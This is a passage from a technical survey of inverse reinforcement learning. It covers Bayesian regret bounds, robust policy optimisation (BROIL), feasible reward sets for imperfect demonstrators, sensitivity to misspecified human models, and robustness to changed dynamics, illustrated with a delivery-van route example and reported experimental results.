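The calculation also assumes independent samples, but each step of a random walk starts from the previous one. In an extreme case, 100 samples might consist of 20 independent rewards, each repeated five times. The second-largest loss is then the largest of the 20, and the confidence falls from 96% to 64%. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran the walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves about 495 samples. Spacing out the samples this way reduces the correlation, but it can't help if the walk never reaches a separate group of plausible rewards. Starting several walks from different weights and comparing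 their results is a better way to detect that problem.

Brown and Niekum also remove duplicate state-action pairs, because they found the posterior is sensitive to pairs that recur much more often than others. If the van's two trips count as one, the two rewards that favour the high street keep a combined probability of 18%, and the 95% quantile rises from 0 to 1. The quantile would stay at 1 even after a hundred identical trips. Removing repeats is sensible if they reflect one habit, but it discards evidence if each trip was a separate choice.

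### Changing the comparator

Brown and Niekum measure loss against the optimal policy for each sampled reward. Their upper bound on this loss is therefore also an upper bound on regret relative to the demonstrator, though a loose one if the demonstrator is poor.

A direct calculation of regret relative to the demonstrator replaces the best return in step 2 with the demonstrator's return. For sampled weights w, the loss becomes w·(μ̂ − μ(π)), where μ̂ is the estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations. Because it relies on this estimate, the calculation can't use off-policy demonstrations. A designer who has only isolated records can instead use the choice model, which predicts what the demonstrator would do in every state under each sampled reward. For example, if the van's driver likes pedestrians, the model predicts that the driver takes the high street on 88% of trips. Always taking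 the bypass then has a regret of 0.88 relative to the driver and 1 relative to the best policy.

### Results on a grid and a simulated highway

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9. They compared it with a Hoeffding-style bound derived from Syed and Schapire's theorem, using policies learned by Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm.

| Demonstrations | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | Syed and Schapire |
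|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so all three figures in the last column are vacuous. Brown and Niekum calculate that the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The formula in their appendix gives about 11,800 for these settings, which doesn't change the conclusion. The limit on the 95% quantile exceeded the true loss in 98% of trials, and the limit on the 99% quantile exceeded it in every trial.

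The older bound gives a stronger guarantee, however, because it holds for every reward in the class, while the Bayesian limit can fail badly for a reward with low prior probability. The experiment also favoured the Bayesian method, because the true rewards came from the same uniform distribution as the prior and the demonstrations were optimal. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, a β of 50 made the limits too low in many trials, but β values above 1 and up to 10 kept them accurate.

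In the driving task, one demonstration showed a car that changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. Brown and Niekum used this demonstration to rank three policies and compared their limit with the largest gap in any feature expectation. That gap is the worst-case regret from the identity given earlier.

| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature gap | 95% quantile limit |
|---|---|---|---|
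| Prefers the right lane and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road and ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and aims for cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature gap ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the lanes differently from the demonstrator. A reward based only on lanes would penalise this heavily, but it has a low posterior probability because it can't explain why the demonstrator kept steering around cars. The test had no true reward, so it supports the ranking of the policies but not the size of the limits.

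### Optimising for the bad cases

A designer may want to choose a policy with a low limit, not just measure the limit of a given policy. Brown and Niekum do this by changing a policy's action in one state at a time, but finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard in general. A quantile also doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond it are. When the van always takes the bypass, the 95% quantile of its loss is 0, but its average loss over the worst 5% of the posterior is 0.65.

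This tail average is the conditional value at risk, and it is easier to optimise. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik propose BROIL, which maximises

λ × (average performance) + (1−λ) × (average performance in the worst tail),

where both averages are over the posterior. At λ = 1 the policy is optimal for the average reward, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts. With N sampled rewards, the tail average equals the maximum over σ of

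σ − Σᵢ max(0, σ − performance under reward i) / ((1−α)N).

One extra variable per sample makes this linear, so BROIL can combine it with LPAL's flow equations and solve a single linear program. The paper reports solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

BROIL's policy can depend on whether performance means the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's. If it means return, then for the van's posterior with a 5% tail, the worst case for the bypass is a reward that penalizes speed, and the worst case for the high street is one that penalizes pedestrians. At λ = 0, BROIL hedges by taking the high street on 37.5% of trips, although the bypass is better with probability 95%. For λ above about 0.21, it always takes the bypass. In the regret form, which subtracts the demonstrator's return, with the demonstrator's feature expectations estimated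 from the two trips, BROIL takes the bypass on every trip at any λ, because leaving the demonstrator's route creates regret.

The paper's grid example shows the same contrast. The demonstration avoided red cells but didn't show how large their penalty was. At λ = 0, the return form's policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because ordinary cells might also carry a penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. The regret form's policy avoided all red cells.

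The linear program needs known dynamics and a finite set of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. It runs the current policy, scores the same trips under every sampled reward and identifies the rewards in the worst tail. It then updates the policy by gradient ascent, giving each reward a weight of λ, plus (1−λ)/(1−α) if the reward is in the tail. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, a reward in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

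One PG-BROIL experiment involves a distribution shift. A simulated arm learned to reach a target from five ranked pairs of demonstrations, none of which entered a marked region. In the test, the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The posterior weight on the region ranged from −1 to 1, with a positive average, so a policy trained on the average reward spent 13.5 steps per episode there. A policy trained with PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more time at the target (102.0 steps against 94.5). The results varied widely between episodes, and training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to 0.

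Neither version of BROIL certifies the policy it returns, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik state that their algorithm "does not guarantee safety". A designer can apply the sorted-loss procedure to the finished policy, preferably with new posterior samples, because the optimiser has already adapted the policy to the original samples.

### Deciding when to stop recording

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses a limit on loss to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior over rewards, plans for the most probable reward, and computes an upper limit on the 95% quantile of the resulting policy's loss. It stops asking when this limit is at or below the user's threshold.

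Users can't easily set a threshold in units of an unknown reward, so the rule divides the loss under each sampled reward by the amount that a uniformly random policy would lose. A value of 0.3 then means 30% of the random policy's loss. The value can exceed 1. If the van always takes the wrong road, its normalised loss is 2, because a random van would take the right road half the time. The division also hides the absolute size of the loss, so the losses of 0.6 and 1 in the van's table both become 2.

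Two details affect the stated confidence. For 100 samples, the paper's printed rank formula gives the third-largest loss, but its derivation requires the second-largest. Checking after every demonstration also makes it more likely that sampling error will stop the process too early. Drawing more posterior samples at each check reduces this risk.

In simulated grid and driving tasks, the rule was almost always right about whether the loss was below the threshold. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that tests the policy on held-out demonstrations. A third rule, which stops when the policy no longer changes, often stopped too soon, because a policy can stay the same when successive demonstrations repeat the same information.

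Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people to teach both tasks, with a threshold of 0.3. The participants didn't know which rule was in use, and they rated each final policy from 1 to 5.

| | Limit on loss | Policy stops changing | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
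| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrated states was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. Although 14% of people's grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal, people taught more efficiently than the simulated demonstrators, which chose states at random. The ratings measure whether people thought the policy matched their intentions, so the study doesn't test whether the limit was correct.

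### Asking for the most useful demonstration

The same posterior can show where another demonstration would help most. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) queries the start state with the highest upper bound on loss. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the number of states needed by about 13%. But a high loss from one start state can come from a bad decision much later in the trajectory, so querying that state may reveal little.

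*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about where the current policy errs. The method aims for a posterior probability of at least 1−δ that the loss is below ε. The paper proves that the expected number of queries is finite for a noisy demonstrator with known β. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, its formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹² queries. In 10 × 10 grids with two possible start states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries. The theorem therefore shows that the method eventually reaches its target, but it doesn't help in planning how many queries to allow.

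Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward weights without a prior and construct a confidence region that is narrow in directions the demonstrations have revealed and wide in the others. The loss in a given environment is at most the squared radius of the region times a factor that is large if good behaviour there depends on the poorly known directions. The learner next requests demonstrations in the environment with the largest factor. The proof requires known features, a known β and an initial round of demonstrations across all the environments. A much shorter initial round was enough in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover it.

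Sampling from the posterior still takes a lot of computation in large problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the posterior to extend Bayesian IRL to higher-dimensional tasks. A certificate depends on the tail of the posterior, so an approximation that predicts typical behaviour well can still give a regret bound that is too low.

### A tight limit that is false

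All these certificates depend on the choice model, and the Bayesian ones also depend on the prior. If the prior gives the true reward zero probability, no amount of data can change that. An overconfident choice model can rule out the true reward almost as firmly. With β = 20, a single bypass trip reduces the combined probability of the two rewards that favour the high street to about 3 in a million. If roadworks had forced the driver onto the bypass that day, the certificate could not be trusted.

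A missing feature is harder to notice. Suppose the company records ten trips through the original junction, all on the bypass, and then sends the van to a second junction. The back road there has a speed score of 0.6 and crosses a weak bridge, while the main road has a speed score of 0.3 and no bridge. Neither road has pedestrians. The driver's true weights are 0 on speed, −0.5 on pedestrians and −0.5 on weak bridges, but the feature list omits bridges.

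After the ten trips, more than 99.999% of the posterior probability is on a dislike of pedestrians or a liking for speed. The back road is optimal under both, so the certified loss for taking it is 0. But the driver would take the main road, and the van's actual regret is 0.5. A broader prior can't fix this, because the two roads differ by only 0.3 in speed and not at all in pedestrians, so no allowed reward on the listed features gives a loss above 0.3. More trips through the first junction would only concentrate the posterior further.

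Recordings from the second junction may leave the certificate unchanged even when the sampled rewards predict them badly. Suppose the driver takes the main road there ten times. Among the four candidate rewards, a dislike of pedestrians now explains the data best, because it is indifferent between the two roads. Under this reward, taking the back road still loses nothing, so the certificate stays at 0. But the same reward gives ten main-road trips in a row a probability of only 1 in 1,024. A designer should therefore test whether the sampled rewards predict the demonstrator's choices in the states the system will meet, separately from computing the limit. With a continuous prior, the sampled rewards could pass even this test, because a dislike of speed would also explain the main-road trips. The van would then choose correctly at this junction but cross a weak bridge wherever the bridge was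 on the slower road.

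## Imperfect demonstrators and changed environments

Bayesian certificates depend on a formula for how often the demonstrator makes each kind of mistake. A designer without such a formula can instead assume an upper bound on the demonstrator's regret, which is the reward lost by acting suboptimally, and keep every reward function consistent with that bound. These functions form the feasible reward set. They can make the same behavior optimal where the demonstrations took place but different behaviors optimal elsewhere.

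### Same choice at home, different choices elsewhere

Kim and colleagues describe the set with linear constraints. They introduce an unknown number v(s) for each state. A reward r belongs to the set if some choice of these numbers satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ × (expected v at the next state), for every state and action, and

(1−γ) × (expected v at the start) − (demonstrator's return) ≤ ε,

where the return uses the normalised occupancy measure. The upper line forces v(s) to be at least the best return available from s. The lower line then keeps the demonstrator's return within ε of the best. Since r and v appear only linearly, a linear program can search the whole set. To fix the scale, rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

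If the reward is instead a weighted sum of the van's two features, and the demonstrator always takes the bypass, the constraints reduce to w₂ − 0.6w₁ ≤ ε. With ε = 0, a reward for speed alone and a penalty for pedestrians alone both satisfy this constraint. Now suppose the company sends the van to another town, where it must choose between a ring road (speed 0.6, pedestrians 0.2) and a lane (speed 0.2, no pedestrians).

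| Weights (speed, pedestrians) | Bypass | High street | Ring road | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both rewards favour the bypass at home, but in the new town the speed-lover would take the ring road and the other driver would take the lane. A wrong guess about the reward loses 0.4 or 0.2, depending on which reward is the true one. Nobody has demonstrated a route in the new town, so the loss there is relative to the best policy under the true reward.

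### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator its own declared level ε and keep only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Adding a demonstrator can therefore only shrink the set, by removing any reward under which that demonstrator's loss would exceed its declared level. The constraints use each demonstrator's visit frequencies, so the recordings must be complete, ordinary trips.

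Suppose a company records three drivers. Each trip starts at one of three junctions, equally often, and the driver makes one choice between a good road and a bad one. Each driver takes the bad road at a different junction and the good road at the other two. The true reward is 1/3 for a good road and 0 for a bad one. The best policy earns 1/3 per trip on average and each driver earns 2/9, so the correct regret level for each driver is 1/9.

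Under a wrong reward that swaps the two roads at junction 1, the driver who is weak at junction 2 makes two mistakes and loses 2/9. This loss exceeds the declared level, so the company can discard that reward even though no driver showed the best policy in full.

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty about the reward by the mismatch, the most that the truly best policy would lose under any reward still in the set. The three drivers' recordings reduce it from 1/3 to 1/6. The reward that produces this loss of 1/6 gives 1/4 to each bad road and 1/12 to each good one.

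They prove two upper bounds on the mismatch, both of which assume that the declared levels are correct. One depends on closeness to the best behaviour:

mismatch ≤ min over mixtures of demonstrators of (distance from the mixture to the best policy + average declared level).

The distance is the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. For the three drivers the bound is 2/3 + 1/9 ≈ 0.78, which is useless because no policy here can lose more than 1/3.

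The other bound is meant for demonstrators who together cover the task, though none of them is good. In essence, it assumes that whenever the best policy loses more than δ under some reward, it still beats one of the demonstrators under that reward by more than that demonstrator's declared level minus δ. The demonstrator's loss is the best policy's loss plus this margin, so it exceeds the declared level and the reward is ruled out. The mismatch is then at most δ.

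This condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a reward is positive for one action that the best policy never takes, and zero for all others, the best policy gets zero reward and can't outperform anyone. The theorem therefore can't give a δ below the largest share of time that some policy could spend on such an action. For the three drivers this share is 1/3, so the theorem adds nothing, even though direct calculation gives 1/6.

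A small mismatch does not bound regret, because constant rewards stay in the set and give the learner no guidance. A designer can bound a particular policy's true loss by computing its largest loss over the whole set. This bound holds if the declared levels are correct, because the true reward is then in the set.

Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that maximises the demonstrators' average return minus the return of a deliberately poor baseline, such as a random policy. For the three drivers, this recovers the true reward exactly.

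### Why likelihood and rankings can fail

Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two common estimators keep a constant error however small the closeness bound is. The maximum-entropy estimator fits one reward to all the recorded actions. Suppose a careful driver takes the bypass on 90% of trips and a reckless driver always takes the high street. With β = 1 for both, the bypass makes up 45% of the recorded choices, so the fitted reward favours the high street by about 0.2. Each additional reckless driver increases the error. Giving the reckless drivers a lower β reduces their influence, but enough of them still outweigh the careful one.

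Recording more reckless drivers does not loosen the constraint that the careful driver's demonstrations place on the feasible set. If the company declares a level of 0.1 for the careful driver and 1 for everyone else, the reward for the high street can exceed the reward for the bypass by at most 0.11.

The ranking estimator, used in T-REX, fits a reward under which better demonstrations score higher than worse ones. The counterexample has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator takes the best action, two nearly always take the middling one, and one takes the worst. The data contain only three comparisons, which rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last. The middling action is favored in two of these comparisons and the best action in only one, so the estimator gives all the reward to the middling action.

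This example depends on leaving out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middling ones. If those two comparisons are added, the same estimator gives all the reward to the best action. The counterexample therefore shows a failure caused by incomplete rankings, whereas the maximum-entropy failure can occur with any amount of data.

### A grid with portals and a language model

In the first experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid containing 20 portals, each of which moved them to another square. In one version, demonstrator k knew how to use k of the portals, so later demonstrators were better. In the other, each knew how to use only one, so adding demonstrators improved coverage but not quality. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the best policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

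| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Improving quality: feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Improving quality: maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Coverage only: feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Coverage only: maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The coverage result is impressive, but the coverage theorem doesn't explain it, although Kim and colleagues suggest that it does. A policy could walk to the middle of the grid and stay there for about 60% of its discounted time, which the best policy never does, so the theorem can't guarantee a mismatch below about 0.6. The table also reports the loss under the one selected reward, whereas the theorems concern the worst reward in the set. The selection rule probably explains much of the result.

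The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Their method succeeded on 63.7% of problems when it learned from one demonstrator and 75.2% when it learned from five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

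The comparison isn't quite even, because the feasible-set method also received a baseline answer in which every tool name was "unknown". Its objective rewards whatever distinguishes the demonstrators from that baseline, so the baseline effectively labeled "unknown" as bad. The maximum-entropy method had no such label, and most of its demonstrators wrote "unknown".

### If the declared levels are wrong

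The method depends entirely on the declared levels, and the experiments hardly test them. Kim and colleagues used 0.1 for every demonstrator in both experiments, even in the grid version where the demonstrators' skill varied widely. They acknowledge that the levels may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance. That requires an independent way to judge the results.

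If the declared levels are too generous, too many rewards remain possible. Suppose the company declares a level of 0.2 instead of 1/9 for each of the three drivers. The selection rule can then put a reward of 0.6 on one good road, 0.4 on another and nothing at the third junction, so the learned policy may take the bad road at that junction.

Swapped levels can do far more damage. Suppose a careful driver always takes the bypass, a reckless one always takes the high street, and the bypass is truly better. If someone declares a level of 0 for the reckless driver and 1 for the careful one, the only remaining rewards rate the high street at least as highly as the bypass. The linear program still has a solution, because a constant reward satisfies any set of declared levels, so solving it doesn't reveal the error. The company can detect the error by also requiring the careful driver to beat the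 reckless one by at least 0.3, since no reward then satisfies all the constraints.

A level is also hard to interpret. The grid has 2,000 state-action pairs whose rewards sum to 1, and no policy's loss can exceed the largest single reward. A level of 0.1 therefore excludes only rewards that put more than a tenth of their total on one pair. A manager who says a driver is "within 10% of the best" is using a different scale.

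Positive levels also never rule out a policy completely. Mixing a reward with a constant reward shrinks every policy's loss in proportion but leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A mixture with a tenth of its weight on the original reward satisfies a level of 0.1 for every possible demonstrator. The levels therefore limit how strongly a remaining reward can favour a bad policy, but avoiding bad policies also depends on the selection rule.

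### Wrong models of human choice

Most IRL algorithms assume a model of behaviour instead of using declared levels. In the three standard models, the demonstrator is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational (as in Bayesian IRL) or maximises causal entropy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask when a wrong model still leads to a good enough reward. They count an inference as successful if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, on a stricter test, ranks all policies in the same order.

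Assuming unlimited data, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each model. The optimality model is highly sensitive to error, the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate error, and the causal-entropy model lies in between. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the conditions to wider classes of behavioural models and also covers transfer.

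A designer can easily assume the wrong discount factor, because nobody observes it. Suppose a driver can deliver a small parcel now, worth 1, or a large one at the next stop, worth 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the large parcel is worth 1.35 today, so the driver chooses it. A designer who assumes γ = 0.5 concludes that the large parcel is worth more than 2. This does no harm on the same route, as long as the planner also uses 0.5. But on a route where the van can deliver either one large parcel or two small ones at the same stop, the planner chooses the large one, which is worth 0.5 less than the two small ones.

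*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that for a very wide class of behavioural models, even an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the dynamics can prevent any guarantee of accurate inference. This can happen through the free term in maximum-entropy rewards, f(s) − γ × (expected f at the next state). If the true γ is 0.99 and the designer uses 0.98, the term no longer cancels out along a trip and leaves a spurious reward of 0.01 times the expected f. This error has no upper limit because f can be arbitrarily large.

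Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they too begin with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any dataset, some demonstrator behaves almost exactly as the model assumes and yet leads maximum likelihood to a reward whose squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. But they construct this demonstrator by changing its action probabilities only at the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to behave like that.

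Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour),

where the average is over the states that the demonstrator visits. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

The bound's usefulness depends heavily on the constant c. In an example with one junction, the only parameter is the difference in return between the two roads, which lies between −1 and 1. With β = 2, c is about 0.42, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error to about 0.22. With β = 20, the demonstrator is so nearly deterministic that c falls below one millionth, and the same divergence gives no useful limit. The bound therefore works best for demonstrators whose mistakes are informative about the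 reward.

Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases and real human demonstrations, in grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, and found that small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward. This is compatible with the negative theory because Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward and every small error, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a unique reward within a bounded class, so one can't choose a huge f. Hong and colleagues also note that an accurate reward doesn't guarantee good performance in an unknown environment, because some environments amplify small disagreements.

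### Choosing one reward for a new environment

Even with a perfect model of behaviour, many rewards remain feasible for the van in the new town. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2026) divides existing methods into three groups. Some choose any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others minimise the largest loss over the feasible set, which can be very cautious and is generally hard to compute. The third group minimises the average loss, which is the approach Lazzati and Metelli develop.

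Averaging makes the computation simple. A policy's average loss is the average of the best possible returns minus the policy's average return. The policy doesn't affect the best possible returns, and because return is linear in the reward, its average return equals its return under the average reward. The designer can therefore compute the average of the feasible rewards, called the centroid, and plan for it as if it were the true reward. The designer can also impose a limit on some cost in the new environment when planning.

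The feasible set is unbounded, so the designer has to cut it off somewhere before averaging, and the shape of the cut-off can change which route is favoured even when the demonstrations are the same. For the van, if the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the centroid is (0.20, −0.29), which favours the ring road by 0.024. If each weight can separately lie between −1 and 1, the centroid is (0.20, −0.44), which favours the lane by 0.008.

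Designers usually treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice is biased. Suppose a driver chooses between a road with one exit and a road with two, and only the exits carry rewards. Each of the three exits is equally likely to be the best, so before seeing any data the designer expects the driver to take the road with two exits two times out of three. Lazzati and Metelli replace this set of rewards with a region that makes every deterministic policy equally likely in advance. They derive a formula for the centroid under each of the three standard models of behaviour and give an algorithm that estimates it from offline demonstrations alone.

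This removes one arbitrary bias, but it doesn't make the average reward the true one. With the first cut-off, a van that takes the ring road could lose up to 0.325. Taking the ring road on 55% of trips minimises the worst-case loss, at 0.18. A designer who must state a regret bound should therefore compute the worst case for the centroid's policy separately. Someone who will send vans to many towns and cares about the average loss has more reason to accept the centroid, if the chosen distribution over rewards is sensible.

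### Demonstrations in several environments

A better remedy, where possible, is to watch the same driver somewhere else. If the driver takes the lane in the new town, that choice rules out the speed-lover's reward. The choice at the home junction left half of all possible directions for the weights, and the two choices together leave about a quarter.

The two choices also determine which road is preferred at some junctions that nobody has demonstrated. The driver preferred a road with 0.6 more speed and 1 fewer pedestrian at home, and one with 0.4 less speed and 0.2 fewer pedestrians in the new town. Half the sum of these differences is 0.1 more speed and 0.6 fewer pedestrians. Every reward that explains both choices must also favour a road that differs from its alternative by these amounts. A designer can check a planned deployment by testing whether each new choice is a combination, with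 non-negative weights, of choices already observed.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the general theory for demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which is easy to check, for two demonstrators to identify the reward, and extends it to more demonstrators, to rewards built from known features and to approximate dynamics. A second environment helps because an adjustment f that leaves behaviour unchanged under one set of dynamics usually changes it under another, so fewer adjustments leave behaviour unchanged in both. If only constant adjustments do, the data identify the reward up to a constant.

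The paper also gives a condition under which any reward compatible with two demonstrators produces an optimal policy in a third environment. This can matter more in practice than fully identifying the reward, because a designer only needs to resolve the differences between rewards that affect the planned use.

There is a negative result for tasks with exogenous variables, which change regardless of what anyone does. For example, if a driver enjoys sunshine, the learner can't infer this from the roads they choose, however many towns they drive in. Missing this preference is harmless while the van can't affect the weather, but a similar omission could matter if the new environment lets the learner influence something the demonstrators could not.

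### Policies that withstand changed dynamics

Planning with an inferred reward requires a model of the new environment. Some methods instead look for a single policy that still copies the demonstrator well if the dynamics shift. The balance-equation method of Agrawal and colleagues, BE-DROIL, solves

min over π, max over dynamics P, of (average copying error at the states the demonstrator would visit under P).

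The dynamics P can differ from the original dynamics by at most ρ in total variation distance for each state and action. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. All recordings come from the original environment.

A lemma shows that if each transition changes by at most ρ, the demonstrator's normalised visit distribution changes by at most ρ/(1−γ). The method can therefore search over weights on the recorded transitions instead of over dynamics. Like DrilDICE, it requires the weighted data to satisfy flow equations. At γ = 0.99, a ρ of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1, and a ρ of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which allows any distribution.

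The weights depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, so the dynamics can vary. For example, if 2 of 100 recorded brakings ended in a skid, the method can account for an environment in which 10 of 100 do. It cannot account for skids if none were recorded.

The theory bounds copying error but does not directly bound reward. If the worst-case error rate over all allowed dynamics is ε, the earlier argument for cloning bounds regret by the squared horizon times ε, measured against a demonstrator who keeps the same policy after the change.

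Agrawal and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots and then altered gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction or motor range. BE-DROIL held up better than plain cloning and an earlier robust method on the hopper, ant and walker. On the half-cheetah, it did best when stiffness changed but declined more steeply when damping or friction increased. They tuned its settings on the ant and used them for all four robots, while the earlier method had separate settings for each robot. They report that minor retuning largely closed the gap.

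In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) apply the same idea to behaviour foundation models. Such a model learns a large family of policies, indexed by a short vector z, from exploratory data without rewards. Given a few demonstrations of a new task, the designer only has to find a suitable z. The standard method picks the z with the smallest average copying error, while the robust versions minimise the worst-case error.

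RBFM-Light moves a share ε of the weight from the states with the smallest errors to the state with the largest. If the policy errs in one of ten equally common states, its average error is 0.1, but with ε = 0.2 the reweighted error is 0.3. RBFM-Heavy adds flow equations like those in BE-DROIL, which limit the shifted weights to those that some dynamics could produce.

They tested both versions on a simulated walker, quadruped and cheetah, with four demonstrated trajectories per task. RBFM-Heavy generally did best under changed dynamics, followed by RBFM-Light and then the standard method, and the gaps widened as the changes grew. The new methods also took much less time than training a robust policy for each task.

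| Method | Time to learn one task, after any pretraining |
|---|---|
| Standard behaviour foundation model | 1 minute |
| RBFM-Light | 5 minutes |
| RBFM-Heavy | 10 minutes |
| Earlier robust cloning method | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| BE-DROIL | 6 hours 10 minutes |

On the walker's flip task, the methods showed no clear difference when pretrained on 100,000 transitions, and differed consistently only with a million. On the quadruped's jumping task, a small uncertainty set gave higher returns in the original environment, but returns fell sharply when the ground changed. A size of 0.8 worked best. The demonstrations came from a pretrained behaviour foundation model, so the family of policies probably contained one very close to the demonstrator's, which makes this an easier test than learning from a human.

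The formal uncertainty sets don't cover the changes in either set of experiments. The simulators are deterministic, so even a slight change in gravity sends the robot to a different next state, and the total variation distance between the original and changed transitions is 1, the maximum. The good results are therefore evidence that preparing for a bad distribution helps in practice, but they don't confirm the guarantee.

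### Keeping the reward or keeping the policy

A robust policy still does what the demonstrator did. This works when the tyres wear a little, but not when the change calls for a different action. Suppose the council diverts bypass traffic onto the high street and opens a relief road with the old bypass's speed and pedestrian scores. A policy that copies the demonstrator, however robustly, still turns towards the bypass and ends up among the pedestrians, where it can lose up to 1. Unless it is indifferent between the two roads, a reward that explains the original trips favours the relief road, so a planner using it takes that road.

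Keeping the reward is better when the designer knows or can simulate the new dynamics and the observed choices determine what to choose in the new environment. If the feasible rewards disagree about a new choice, the designer should collect a demonstration for that choice or hedge between the rewards. A robust policy is more useful when the change is small but the designer cannot model it in advance, and the demonstrator's actions would still be right. It also needs no list of features, so the designer cannot omit one by mistake. But it can only handle conditions similar to some in the recordings.

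## Applying the methods to driving

Drivers decide which roads to take and how to steer and brake among other vehicles over the next few seconds. Researchers have inferred rewards from human drivers for both kinds of decision, but the assumptions behind a regret bound fit route choice much better than they fit steering and braking in traffic.

### Inferring how drivers choose routes

For a route planner, the state is the current road segment, an action is a turn onto another segment, and the features of a segment include its travel time, length and speed limit. The designer knows the dynamics from the map, and one car's choice of route barely affects anyone else.

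The work on maximum-entropy IRL used data from Pittsburgh taxi drivers. A companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), trained a model on the routes of more than 25 drivers to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of an unfinished trip. The reward depended on types of road rather than individual roads, so it also applied to streets that the drivers had never used.

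*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) extends the approach to a worldwide network with 200 million states. Its training data contain 110 million trips, and training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years. At this scale, inferring a reward has a practical advantage over learning a policy, because a policy would need different turns for every destination, whereas the designer can compute each segment's reward once and then find routes with ordinary software.

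To save computation, the method assumes that drivers choose among all routes with some randomness for the next H steps, then take the single best route. With H = 10, it trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate. The size of the reward model affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. In nine cities, maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward reproduced 45.2% of held-out car trips exactly. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustment for every road segment raised this to 50.1%, and switching to the new algorithm raised it to 50.3%. Worldwide, the final model matched 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties.

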